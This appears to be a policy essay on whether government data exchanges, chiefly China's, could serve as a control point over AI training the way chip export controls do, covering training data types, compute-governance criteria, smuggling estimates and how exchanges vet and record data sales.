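# State data exchanges as a point of leverage for governing AI model training

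## Training data, data exchanges and what makes an input to AI controllable

A data exchange is a marketplace that a government sets up or supervises, where sellers list datasets and data services, the operator checks them, and buyers pay for the right to use them. China has gone furthest in building such markets. Other governments use permits to give outside users access to health records or battlefield footage. Some of those users build artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. A government that controls how developers get that data might therefore be able to monitor, steer or stop the training.

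The United States already tries to govern AI training through a different input. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train large models. The supply of those chips has several points of leverage, where one body can observe the use of an input, set conditions on it or stop it. It is much less clear that the supply of data has any, because data differs from hardware in almost every way that matters for control.

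### How data enters a model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer cuts a very large body of general text into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, this gives the model a command of language and broad knowledge. Most of the text comes from the public web, and developers license more from publishers and picture libraries.

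Post-training covers the later stages, which shape skills and behaviour with smaller and more specialised data. This data includes demonstrations, in which a person or another model writes a good answer for the model to imitate. It also includes comparisons, in which graders rank several answers and the developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict the ranking. In reinforcement learning, the main model then makes many attempts, the reward model scores them, and the training program strengthens whatever scored well. A training environment extends this method to longer work by simulating a task or workplace with automatic grading. For example, it might contain a copy of a software project with a fault, and tests that only a correct repair will pass. A developer that buys an environment gets a task and a way of grading it, with perhaps very little text.

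Post-training has become more important relative to pre-training. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training computation, according to a 2025 essay by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Their main example of the shift is OpenAI's o1, which they think was GPT-4o with additional "reasoning training", a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems in steps. They guess that this training used less than a tenth as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77 per cent, though part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

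The shift both helps and hinders anyone hoping to control data. It makes small, specialised collections more valuable relative to more web text, and a marketplace might plausibly hold such collections. But developers can also produce this material as synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a model or simulation rather than collected from people or the world. The same essay gives the example of Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developer used models to generate whole post-training environments, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes.

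### Exchanges, portals and secure environments

The platforms governments use to supply data differ mainly in how much the operator learns about the user and how long it retains control of the data.

An open-data portal is a public website where anyone may download government datasets, usually for free and without giving a reason. The operator can count downloads, but it seldom knows who used the data to train which models, and it has no practical way to recall a file after it has been downloaded.

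Trades on a data exchange involve named parties and a contract. The exchange's operator can know the seller, the buyer and the product, require documents before listing a dataset, and refuse to list it. How long this control lasts depends on the product. A buyer of a file gets a copy, while a buyer of a data service sends queries and receives answers, and the seller keeps the underlying records.

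A secure processing environment is a controlled computer system where approved users analyse data they cannot download. The operator of such a system for health records can admit a research team for a stated purpose, log what the team runs, and inspect the results before the team can take them out. Of these designs, it keeps the operator in control the longest and is the least convenient for users.

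Developers can bypass all of these exchanges by scraping the web, generating synthetic data, or buying data directly from a seller, which is known as off-exchange trade. So the existence of an exchange is weak evidence of leverage, which depends on whether anyone can control the kind of input traded there.

### The test for chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of what makes an input to AI controllable. It compares the three technical inputs to a model, which are data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"), and concludes that compute is the one governments could best use to govern AI because it has four properties. Outsiders can find large-scale use of it (detectability), holders can keep others from using it (excludability), and regulators can measure, report and verify it (quantifiability).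 Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating steps that others cannot quickly replace.

A developer that wants to train a leading model without its government's knowledge needs thousands of specialised chips, more often tens of thousands, wired together in a building that may cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the class above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, so a regulator has few places to look. If the developer rents the chips, their owner can disconnect it, and nobody else can use the chips while the developer occupies them. A regulator can count the chips and multiply by their rated speed to estimate how large a training run the site could support. The developer also cannot easily turn to another supplier. In 2020 the Taiwanese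 manufacturer TSMC had around 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depended in turn on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre graphics chips. A government with influence over two or three of these companies has influence over everyone who depends on their products.

Even where the method works best, it is incomplete. A satellite picture of a data centre does not show which models are being trained there, or whether any are. Finding out requires the owner to monitor its customers and report on them, which raises questions of privacy and commercial secrecy.

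From the four properties Sastry and colleagues derive three capacities that a government gains:

- **Visibility** is knowing who develops and uses advanced AI. A government could require cloud companies to report large training runs, or keep an international register of chips.
- **Allocation** is influencing who gets the input and for what, for instance by subsidising some projects and starving others.
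- **Enforcement** is making rules stick. Proposals range from limits on how many chips can be networked together to hardware that runs a very large job only when several parties consent.

They also rated the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same four properties.

| Input or output | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
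| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are the judgements of a group of specialists, several of whom worked at OpenAI, and are not based on measurements. They date from early 2024, and the rating for compute has since been tested at length in practice.

### The record of chip controls to late 2026

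American policy on chip exports has moved back and forth. The United States tightened its 2022 controls in 2023 and again in April 2025. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began case-by-case review of exports to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia training chip.

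The conditions it attached show in detail what leverage looks like. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country. Each condition relies on one of the four properties. For example, the volume cap requires a good that can be counted, and the laboratory test requires a physical one.

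A supplier has leverage only as long as the customer's government wants the goods. The US government approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason. By then the Chinese government was holding back imports as well, to reduce its dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval.

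Renting chips abroad was a larger gap in the export controls. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore and use its computing power from China. Alibaba and ByteDance trained leading models at least partly this way, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. Guidance of 31 May 2026 closed one route. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, explain that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the firm itself is located. Data centres owned by non-Chinese firms could still rent computing power to Chinese companies.

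A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, above a fixed total of processing performance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites sharing workloads count as one system, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster in two. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need one too, with an exclusion for American companies. The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, but anyone relying on that exception has to know what the tenant is running, which cannot be determined by counting chips. The same rule formally repealed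 the Diffusion Rule, which had gone unenforced for a year and a half. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes that restricted chips worth billions of dollars reached data centres that Chinese AI companies use during that time.

Smugglers supplied a good deal more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One takes the chips that indictments and press investigations found leaving the legal supply chain and scales the figure up for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of resellers in China by the volume each handles. The two roughly agree, but both depend on a guess about how much smuggling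 goes undetected, which accounts for most of the width of the range. Customs figures are a cruder check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* records that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports.

Despite leaks on this scale, export controls have clearly made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, though they have not come near to giving Washington a veto over Chinese training runs. By Epoch AI's count from customs and production data, 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, so including them would not change these shares much even if the customs count missed them all. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China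 Have?* gives China a higher share, around an eighth of the world's compute, partly because it includes capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. China is also not close to replacing foreign chips with its own, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Export controls are only one cause of the gap between the two countries, since American companies also have more money to spend.

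Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and that proxy is becoming less reliable even when no one evades the rules. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations of training compute. Such a total counts an operation of reasoning training the same as one of pre-training, though the reasoning operation can add far more capability. It can also leave out the computation that went into a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller one learns to copy. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that capability increasingly comes from deployment, when a developer lets a finished model make many attempts at a problem or connects it to tools and memory. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds remain useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look but cannot serve as a regulatory regime on their own. Epoch AI and its co-writers largely agree,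 and note that compute can still be audited after the fact and compared between companies.

That decline is one reason to look at data again. If the amount of computation is now a poorer guide to what a model can do, the content of its training data might be a better one.

### The same test applied to data

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) makes the fullest case for using data in this way and acknowledges the difficulties. Data is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use of a dataset leaves just as much of it for the next. It is often non-excludable, because nobody can reliably keep others from a dataset once it is online. Anyone can also hide data or copy it without loss at almost no cost.

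Suppose the secretive developer from the chip example wants a dataset that its government has forbidden it to use. It needs only one copy, which may fit on a hard drive that a person can carry across a border. The original holder may never notice the copying. If the authorities find and delete one copy, others survive. After training, the developer can delete its own copy, and an inspector then has to infer from the model's behaviour whether the data was used in training.

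"Medium" is a fair rating for excludability, because it depends so much on timing. A holder who has never released a dataset can exclude everyone by keeping it private. After the first uncontrolled release, the holder can rely only on contract and criminal law, which work best against people with something to lose in the same jurisdiction. Sastry and colleagues recall the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, which is also an intangible good. But law does bind large companies with a domestic business to protect. Tom's Hardware notes that although Alibaba and ByteDance moved their training runs abroad, private data could not leave China, so any further training on Chinese users' data had to happen there. The restriction determined where part of the training took place without affecting what the models could learn.

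Measuring data helps a regulator less than measuring chips does. Tokens or records are easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to their effect. Hausenloy and colleagues cite work in which cheap and covert fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) made a model unsafe. A size threshold, which works tolerably for compute, would miss such a dataset and catch many harmless web archives.

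Supply is also scattered. Hausenloy and colleagues trace a chain from everyone who posts, films, publishes or keeps business records, through web crawlers, processing teams and specialist vendors, to the developer. No step in it resembles ASML's position in chipmaking. Some kinds of data are concentrated, however. A national health service may hold nearly all of a country's patient records, and an army may hold its own combat footage. A government that controls such a collection has something valuable, but only to developers who need that kind of data.

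Synthetic data weakens control further, because a developer that makes its own data needs no supplier. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Hausenloy and colleagues judged that it was not yet a viable replacement for human data, though it might become the main source in the long term. Developers were already using it to supplement human data. Microsoft, which relied on synthetic data unusually heavily for phi-4, used about a quarter of the model's pre-training compute to generate text with a stronger model, according to Epoch AI's figures. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a model under effective controls could not produce dangerous training data for others, but they accept that this does not address models outside those controls, or a developer's own model before it adds safeguards.

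They counter all this with an argument from scarcity. The data a developer needs grows roughly in proportion to its compute. The stock of good public text is finite, and they cite estimates that developers will exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. After that, extra chips bring diminishing returns unless the developer finds new data. They conclude that scarcity "creates natural control points for governance", since whoever controls access to the remaining good data can slow the growth of models.

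The argument has force, but scarcity alone does not make data controllable. A scarce good can still have thousands of sellers, and a buyer refused by one can easily turn to another. For control, the scarce data must also be held by a few parties or pass through a few intermediaries on its way to developers. The forecast of exhaustion also concerns public text for pre-training, while much of the recent gain in capability has come from post-training, where the scarce inputs are expert judgement and well-built tasks. Whether those inputs pass through any government's platform has to be established for each market.

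A better reason to care about data is that it can reveal what a developer is training a model to do. The same chip can run a weather forecast or a search for a more transmissible virus, but a dataset is about a particular subject. A request for measurements of how mutations change a pathogen therefore tells a supplier something about the developer's project. Hausenloy and colleagues also stress that compute governance regulates the resource without addressing harmful content, whereas removing hazardous material from the training set can keep a model from learning it. This advantage shrinks as capabilities become more general. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that some abilities do not clearly trace to particular training examples, and a model that learns to reason well from mathematics and code applies that skill in fields for which its developer never bought data.

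### The argument for exchanges, in five premises

Hausenloy and colleagues list fifteen mechanisms for governing training data. Producers would hide traceable markers in sensitive documents, vendors would establish who their customers are, and developers would filter their datasets and report them to a government auditor. None of the fifteen sends data through a state-run marketplace. The marketplaces they mention, Kaggle and Amazon's AWS Data Exchange, belong to private companies. In their scheme, the government sets standards and receives reports, while others handle the data.

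An argument that state exchanges could supply the missing hold needs all of the following premises:

1. Developers need data that they can neither scrape from the web nor make for themselves.
2. That data passes through a platform that a state runs or supervises.
3. The platform's operator can see who uses the data and for what, and can set conditions on the use.
4. Those conditions bear on dangerous capabilities or behaviour in the trained model.
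5. A developer whom the operator refuses cannot cheaply get the same data, or an adequate substitute, elsewhere.

Premises 1 and 2 are about markets, and they can conflict. The data developers want most may be the data its owners prefer to sell privately, at a negotiated price and out of competitors' sight. A government can try to force the trade onto its platform, or attract it with subsidies and legal certainty. It can also put its own data there without having to persuade anyone.

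Premise 3 depends on the platform's design. An exchange's record of a sale shows the parties and the price but not the training run, just as a customs officer who clears a shipment of chips does not see the model trained on them. A secure processing environment can give the operator a closer view of the training run, because the data is used on the operator's own machines.

Premise 4 separates safety from the other purposes a government may have. An operator can strictly check that a seller had the right to sell, that a dataset contains no personal details, or that its contents are politically acceptable, without lowering the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon or deceives the people supervising it. Chip controls never faced quite this problem, since they act on scale, and scale has some relation to nearly every capability. Conditions on data have to target the kinds of data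 that affect these risks, which requires someone to know which kinds those are.

The chip record is most instructive on Premise 5, because smuggling prices show how much more a refused buyer has to pay. In two cases for which Epoch AI gives both figures, one reseller charged about $230 million for chips worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price, and another charged about $103 million for chips worth $50 million. The refused buyers therefore paid between about a quarter more and double, faced delay and legal risk, and could not make up the shortfall by copying chips they already had. A developer refused data may pay almost nothing extra if a copy is in circulation. Otherwise it has to pay to collect or generate a substitute, which costs very little for web text but may be prohibitively expensive for a decade of one country's hospital records, if the developer really needs hospital records.

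An exchange can be of some use even if only some of the premises hold. If only the second and third hold, its operator gains modest visibility into what cooperative developers are buying. If the fifth also holds, the operator can decide which companies get a valuable resource. Governments have many reasons unrelated to dangerous models to want that power. All five must hold for the operator to stop an unwilling developer on safety grounds.

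## China's data exchanges: how data is listed, checked, sold and recorded

China's first data exchange opened more than a decade ago, and about fifty now exist. Their record is relevant to two of the premises above: that the data that developers need passes through a state-supervised platform, and that the platform's operator can see who uses the data and for what.

### From Guiyang to the February 2026 opinion

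The first exchange was a company in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province in the south-west. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) dates it to 2014, and it began trading in 2015. Other cities opened exchanges after the five-year plan of March 2016 called for a national big-data strategy. The exchanges did little trade, partly because nobody had settled the rules for buying and selling data.

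A second wave of exchanges opened after April 2020, when the central leadership declared data a "factor of production" on a par with land, labour, capital and technology. Beijing opened an exchange in March 2021, Shanghai in November and Shenzhen in December. A year later the *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2022), usually called the Data Twenty Articles, set out a national framework. It provided for trading both on and off the exchanges, and directed exchanges to leave dealing to "data merchants", companies that collect, process and sell data.

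Provincial governments license the exchanges, but most are ordinary for-profit companies, as the legal scholars Hou and Shi (2026) explain in *The Dual Nature of Data Exchanges*. The number of exchanges is uncertain. Hou and Shi put it above 60 in early 2025, while Liu, Wei and Liu (2026), in *Research on Data Circulation Service System*, count 51 in April of that year, of which only 40 had a working website. Many exchanges publicised their first sale but very little after that.

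The central government has become fairly frank about the exchanges' limited trading. The National Data Administration's *National Data Work Conference Calls for Accelerated Cultivation of Three Types* (2026) describes their transaction volumes as "still relatively small" and warns against equating founding an exchange with creating a market. The agency, established in 2023, is responsible for developing China's data economy.

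In February 2026 it issued an opinion on data intermediaries together with the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the securities regulator. The policy recognises three kinds of intermediary:

- Exchanges match buyers with sellers, write trading rules and offer compliance services.
- Platform companies run the cloud services, industrial networks and other infrastructure over which firms in an industry pass data to each other.
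- Data merchants include labelling companies, local data groups and firms that sell products made from their own data.

The National Data Administration calls the platform companies the "main driving force" of data circulation within industries, and the exchanges "explorers" of rules. So the government no longer expects most data to pass through an exchange. The new policy, which Hou and Shi quote, is to "strictly control" the number of exchanges and merge some in due course. Tan Tianyi, a researcher at the Guangzhou exchange, is more hopeful. In *New Policy on Data Circulation Service Institutions Implemented* (2026), Tan expects exchanges to grow from trading venues into "market operators" that set rules and build trust.

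*China to boost AI-focused data trading* (Cheng, 2026) reports that datasets for AI are a priority of the opinion. The opinion encourages intermediaries to build such datasets with leading companies and to offer AI developers data processing and even model training. It also encourages barter, in which a company exchanges data for services, orders or a model. Barter may suit companies that dislike putting a price on their data, though it will make the trade harder to measure.

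### One dataset on the Shanghai exchange

In 2026 AgiBot, a Shanghai maker of humanoid robots, bought several thousand hours of training data from a robotics centre in Hubei province. The data covers actions such as holding a cup, gripping a plate and folding clothes. AgiBot's robots folded clothes 50 per cent more efficiently after training on it, according to *Trends in Big Data Use in China* (2026) by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. JETRO classes the sale as off-exchange because the two organisations contracted directly.

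Suppose they had instead used the Shanghai Data Exchange, which had nearly 3,000 products in mid-2024. Shanghai's rules specify what happens at some of the steps, and other provinces' rules show what an exchange may ask for at the others.

Both parties would first register. An exchange typically asks for a corporate entity and a named legal representative, so the operator learns each party's legal identity. If the buyer is a data merchant acting for a client, the operator may never learn the client's name.

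The Hubei centre would then register the dataset and explain where it came from. Sellers in Hubei submit a sample, proof of the source and documents showing that the data is lawful. Under Shandong's guidelines, the exchange checks the source, the quality and whether people consented to the use of their personal information. The operator learns from documents like these what the recordings show and how the centre made them. But it has examined only a sample, and it trusts the centre's account of the remaining thousands of hours.

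The compliance review comes next. Hou and Shi note that the Shanghai exchange's listing rules require it to check only the form of an application and leave the substance to other service providers, so the operator knows that someone has vouched for the data. Guiyang's exchange does review substance, but only how the seller processed the product. Stricter rules apply to "important data", an official category for data whose misuse could harm national security or the economy. Shanghai's 2023 guidelines require a security assessment and the regulator's consent before such data changes hands.

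None of these checks covers what a model might learn from the data. The government's *Implementation Plan for Improving the Security Governance of Data Circulation* aims to safeguard national security and to protect personal information and trade secrets. A collection of hazardous laboratory protocols could pass the checks if its paperwork was in order, unless an official had already classed it as important.

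After the review, the exchange publishes a listing. Buyers can browse the listings or post a request for data they cannot find. The operator may learn more from a request than from a sale, since a request describes what a developer is missing. Shanghai also introduced "data asset cards" in 2025, which Hou and Shi cite as an example of how an exchange could fix a dataset's sensitivity, purpose and limits of authorisation in a structured record. A card for the robot data might list the purpose as "training of robot control models". The operator would learn from it what any buyer may do with the data, but not much about what AgiBot intends.

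The parties then negotiate a price and sign a contract. The National Data Administration and the market regulator published four model contracts in July 2025. One of them, the *Data Intermediary Service Contract (Model Text)* (2025), is recommended, and the parties may alter it. If the contract restricts the purpose for which the data may be used and the exchange keeps a copy, the exchange's operator learns of the restriction. But AgiBot could truthfully give the purpose as "development of humanoid robots" without naming any AI model.

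If the centre then sends files, the operator can confirm the delivery and the payment but can't see what happens to the data afterwards. If the buyer queries the data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another, someone can keep counting the requests and can block them. JETRO lists privacy-preserving computation and blockchain records among the techniques that exchanges require participants to use. A blockchain entry is good evidence that a transfer took place on a certain day, but it doesn't record how the data is used later.

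Finally, the exchange files the documents from registration, negotiation, contract, settlement and delivery. Hubei and Inner Mongolia require exchanges to keep these documents for at least 20 years, so an investigator could establish years later that AgiBot bought this dataset from this seller. The file would not show whether AgiBot trained on the data, which model it trained, or whether it gave a copy to someone else.

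An exchange operator can sometimes guess a buyer's purpose from the listing alone. In one sale on the Shanghai exchange, a credit-data company called Jinrun turned motorway toll records into indicators of how often and how far a lorry travels and how heavily it is loaded. Bank of Shanghai bought the product to assess applicants for commercial-vehicle loans. Listings for code, scientific text or expert demonstrations reveal much less about the buyer's purpose, because a developer can train almost any general model on such data.

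### What the law requires of an intermediary

The Data Security Law of 2021 requires data-trading intermediaries to have the seller explain the source of the data, to verify the identities of both parties, and to keep records of the verification and the transaction. These requirements resemble a bank's duties to identify its customers, with the large omission that the intermediary need not ask what the buyer wants the data for. An exchange may ask anyway, but a buyer who dislikes the question can go to another exchange or avoid exchanges altogether.

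The duties also apply only when there is an intermediary. AgiBot's actual purchase had none, so no third party had to verify or record anything. A national standard on the security of data trading, due to take effect in July 2026, covers trade both on and off the exchanges. It may narrow the difference in formal requirements, but it does not add an outside observer to private deals.

The same law requires exchanges to cooperate with the police and the state security organs. Hoffman describes this as a duty to provide data on demand, and it applies to exchanges because they hold data. The duty gives the security organs access to the exchanges' records without giving a safety regulator any particular role.

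### How much of the market the exchanges reach

Official exchanges accounted for around 20 per cent of China's data transactions in 2024, up from under 5 per cent in 2021. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, takes these figures from Ran Guo of the Asia Society Policy Institute. The exchanges' turnover is less impressive than this growth in share.

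| Exchange | Opened | Volume in 2023 (billion yuan) | Total since opening (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | December 2021 | 5 | 8.4 by March 2024 |
| Guiyang | 2015 | 2 | 4.9 by August 2024 |
| Beijing | March 2021 | 2 | 4.5 by June 2024 |
| Shanghai | November 2021 | 1.1 | 2.5 by June 2024 |

The four exchanges' volumes for 2023 total 10.1 billion yuan, or about $1.5 billion. That is about 5 per cent of the Chinese data market, which is estimated at more than 200 billion yuan a year.

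Smaller exchanges account for only part of the difference. The U.S.-China Commission lists twelve more, mostly with totals covering several years, and those totals add up to 19.8 billion yuan. Even if all that trade had happened in one year, the sixteen exchanges together would have reached 29.9 billion yuan, or 15 per cent of the market.

The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what the shares measure. The 20 per cent covers transactions "through or registered with" an exchange, so it can include deals that companies made privately and registered afterwards. It is also for 2024, a year later than the volumes in the table. And it may be a share of the number of deals, which could differ greatly from the share by value.

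The distinction between a sale and a filing matters more for leverage than the exact percentages. An exchange can refuse to list a product if it brokers the sale, but if it files a finished deal, it gains a record of data that may already have changed hands. If both estimates are roughly right, the exchanges have some record of up to a fifth of the trade and could have refused a much smaller part. Filing may well grow, because the December 2025 draft of the opinion would have exchanges set up procedures for filing contracts, according to a summary by the investor service Webull.

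All these figures are uncertain. The exchanges do not publish detailed totals, so analysts piece them together from research institutes, trade journals and news reports. It is often unclear whether a figure covers one year or several, and whether it includes deals that an exchange only registered. For Guiyang's total in August 2024, JETRO gives 4.95 billion yuan, while the state news agency Xinhua gives 5.4 billion in a headline. The market estimate is no more reliable. It comes from a January 2026 press article, so dividing 2023 sales by it mixes years. At the end of 2025 the National Data Administration was still calling for research into how to measure the trade.

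Other evidence suggests that the exchanges play a modest role. Most trading platforms complete fewer than 50 transactions a year, according to studies cited by Liu and colleagues. Government agencies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange as of 2023. Yet 66 per cent of leading Chinese companies bought data in 2024, according to an official survey reproduced by JETRO, so companies are generally willing to pay for data, but most buy it outside the exchanges.

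### Why large technology companies stay away

The companies with the most useful data have the least reason to list it on an exchange. A shopping or video platform uses data from millions of interactions to improve its service, which attracts more interactions. Selling the records would help competitors do the same. Hou and Shi describe how the largest internet companies keep data inside their own ecosystems and prefer to sell products and services made from it, which earn more than the data would.

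Data is also awkward to sell in any public marketplace. A buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, but after a close look it may no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Two companies that know each other can manage the problem with a confidentiality agreement, a trial and a custom contract, and JETRO lists flexibility and secrecy as the main attractions of off-exchange trade. An exchange adds another party that sees the sample, the negotiations and the terms.

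Distrust of the state makes this worse. In 2020 the government began a long campaign against the large technology companies, partly to curb their collection and use of data without official oversight. The U.S.-China Commission reports that these companies remain wary of state-led exchanges and doubt the quality of the services on offer. Sellers also cannot be sure that the current legal arrangement will last, because Chinese policy recognises rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to manage data products, but leaves ownership undefined.

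Officials have tried to persuade large technology companies to use the exchanges. When the February 2026 opinion came out, the head of the National Data Administration was holding round-table meetings whose participants included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei. These companies are among China's leading AI developers, so their absence from the exchanges would matter more than that of many small firms. So far there is little sign of change. In October, *Cultivating the Data Industry Takes a Long Run of Capacity-Building* (Chen, 2026) noted that state enterprises and research institutes had dominated that year's national data competition, while leading private companies had taken only a limited part. The retailer JD has meanwhile launched its own data marketplace for robot training.

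This is a serious problem for Premise 2. Developers may well need data they cannot scrape or generate, but at present they can mostly get it without a state exchange.

### Exchanges as gatekeepers

Hou and Shi want to give the exchanges clearer duties. They borrow the idea of a gatekeeper from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who used it in 1986 for a third party that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding its support. For example, an auditor can stop a fraudulent share issue by refusing to sign the company's accounts, despite having no power to arrest the directors. Hou and Shi argue that a data exchange is in a similar position with the trades it hosts.

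China's securities law governs stock exchanges mainly through prohibitions, whereas the Data Security Law and local rules already require data exchanges to take certain steps. Hou and Shi would build on these duties by requiring an exchange to admit traders without discrimination and publish clear lists of what they may and may not sell. The exchange would also review the substance of a dataset's source, rights, quality and security, going beyond Shanghai's current review of form. It would prepare for security incidents, keep the whole transaction confidential, and delete any raw data it held once the deal ended. An exchange that failed to take reasonable care would be liable for the harm, with stricter liability in exceptional cases. Regulators would decide which exchanges qualify as gatekeepers and review that decision as the market changed.

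Hou and Shi are equally worried about giving the exchanges too much power. An exchange is a company that competes with data merchants, yet it makes rules for them, often jointly with a local government. Chinese law bars futures exchanges from trading futures but has no similar rule for data exchanges. An exchange could therefore use its power over its own market to disadvantage outside rivals, for instance by punishing traders who meet on the exchange and complete the deal elsewhere. They borrow a remedy from the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to let their business users deal with customers through other channels.

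That remedy makes sense as competition policy but is a weak way to control data. Kraakman's auditor is effective because the issuer needs its signature, whereas a data seller can trade without an exchange, and Hou and Shi would protect its freedom to do so. They would treat an exchange as a gatekeeper only if it held a "bottleneck position", meaning a large, lasting and hard-to-replace share of a market. On the figures above, few exchanges would qualify nationally, though one might in a specialised market or for a particular region's public data. The duties would usefully improve the information an exchange holds about its own trades, but would do little to bring other trades within its reach.

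### The plan for a few national exchanges

Liu and colleagues would go much further. Liu Wei works at the Shanghai Data Exchange, and Wei Zhilin is general manager of its counterpart in Jiangsu province. Their model is China's financial markets, where three stock exchanges and five futures exchanges serve about 300 brokerages. The futures market once looked rather like today's data market, with more than 50 exchanges at the end of 1993. The government cut the number to 14, and then to three in 1998.

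They propose choosing three to five of the existing data exchanges by competition and giving them legal authority as national exchanges. These would write the market's rules, vet every trader and product before listing, publish restrictions on use, and supervise each trade from the first offer to delivery. One would handle data related to national security, including public data, and another would handle cross-border sales. The remaining exchanges would become licensed trading companies, similar to stockbrokers. Third parties would audit, value and certify the data.

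This would make oversight easier. A developer refused by one national exchange could not turn to fifty others, and a supervisor would have only a few sets of records to check. It would also end the competition between the exchange and its own members that worries Hou and Shi, but only once the market had matured. Until then, Liu and colleagues would let existing exchanges keep both regulating and trading. Two of the three writers work for exchanges that could win the new status, so their confidence in it warrants some caution.

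Data differs from shares in the way that matters most for control, because a dataset works just as well without an entry in any register, while a listed share exists as a register entry and a buyer does not fully own it until the register changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that data can be copied and recommend borrowing selectively from finance, but their plan restructures on-exchange trade without banning private sales. Closing fifty exchanges and strengthening five could leave the other 80 or 95 per cent of the market off the exchanges.

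The state can more easily require trade to go through exchanges when it already controls the data. Guizhou's regulations direct trade in public data through authorised exchanges, and Hebei encourages state-owned companies to list their data products. The central government has also created a national dataset catalogue and a state data company, China National Data Group, which may give it more direct influence over such data than the exchanges do.

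### Rewards for volume

Even an exchange that traders have to use might be a poor supervisor, because it gains from completing sales. The Beijing exchange waives its admission fee to attract traders and charges for supporting, arranging and delivering transactions. Outsiders also compare exchanges by trading volume. An operator that asks a buyer awkward questions about its model therefore risks losing both the sale and the customer.

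Hou and Shi concede that tighter review raises costs and discourages companies from joining. A related Chinese market shows how quickly formal activity can stop reflecting real use. Since 2024 companies have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts, and some have issued securities against it. The government stopped approving new securities of this kind in June 2026. Underwriting had been weak, and many issuers were local-government financing companies using the securities to get round debt limits. Market participants thought the underlying data was unlikely to earn much. High totals for registered data or completed sales could likewise be poor evidence that anyone is using the data, let alone that anyone has checked it carefully.

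Chen proposes that officials stop judging the exchanges by volume and reward them instead for building standards and trust. Most Chinese companies still use data chiefly in-house, and Chen argues that sharing between partners has to mature before large-scale trade can. It would also help to separate the exchange from the dealers, as both the Data Twenty Articles and Liu and colleagues envisage, and to impose liability for careless review. These reforms could make an operator more willing to refuse a bad dataset, but they would do little about a dangerous buyer of a lawful one, because the operator would still have no duty to ask about the buyer's model and no expertise to judge the answer.

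### The surveillance objection

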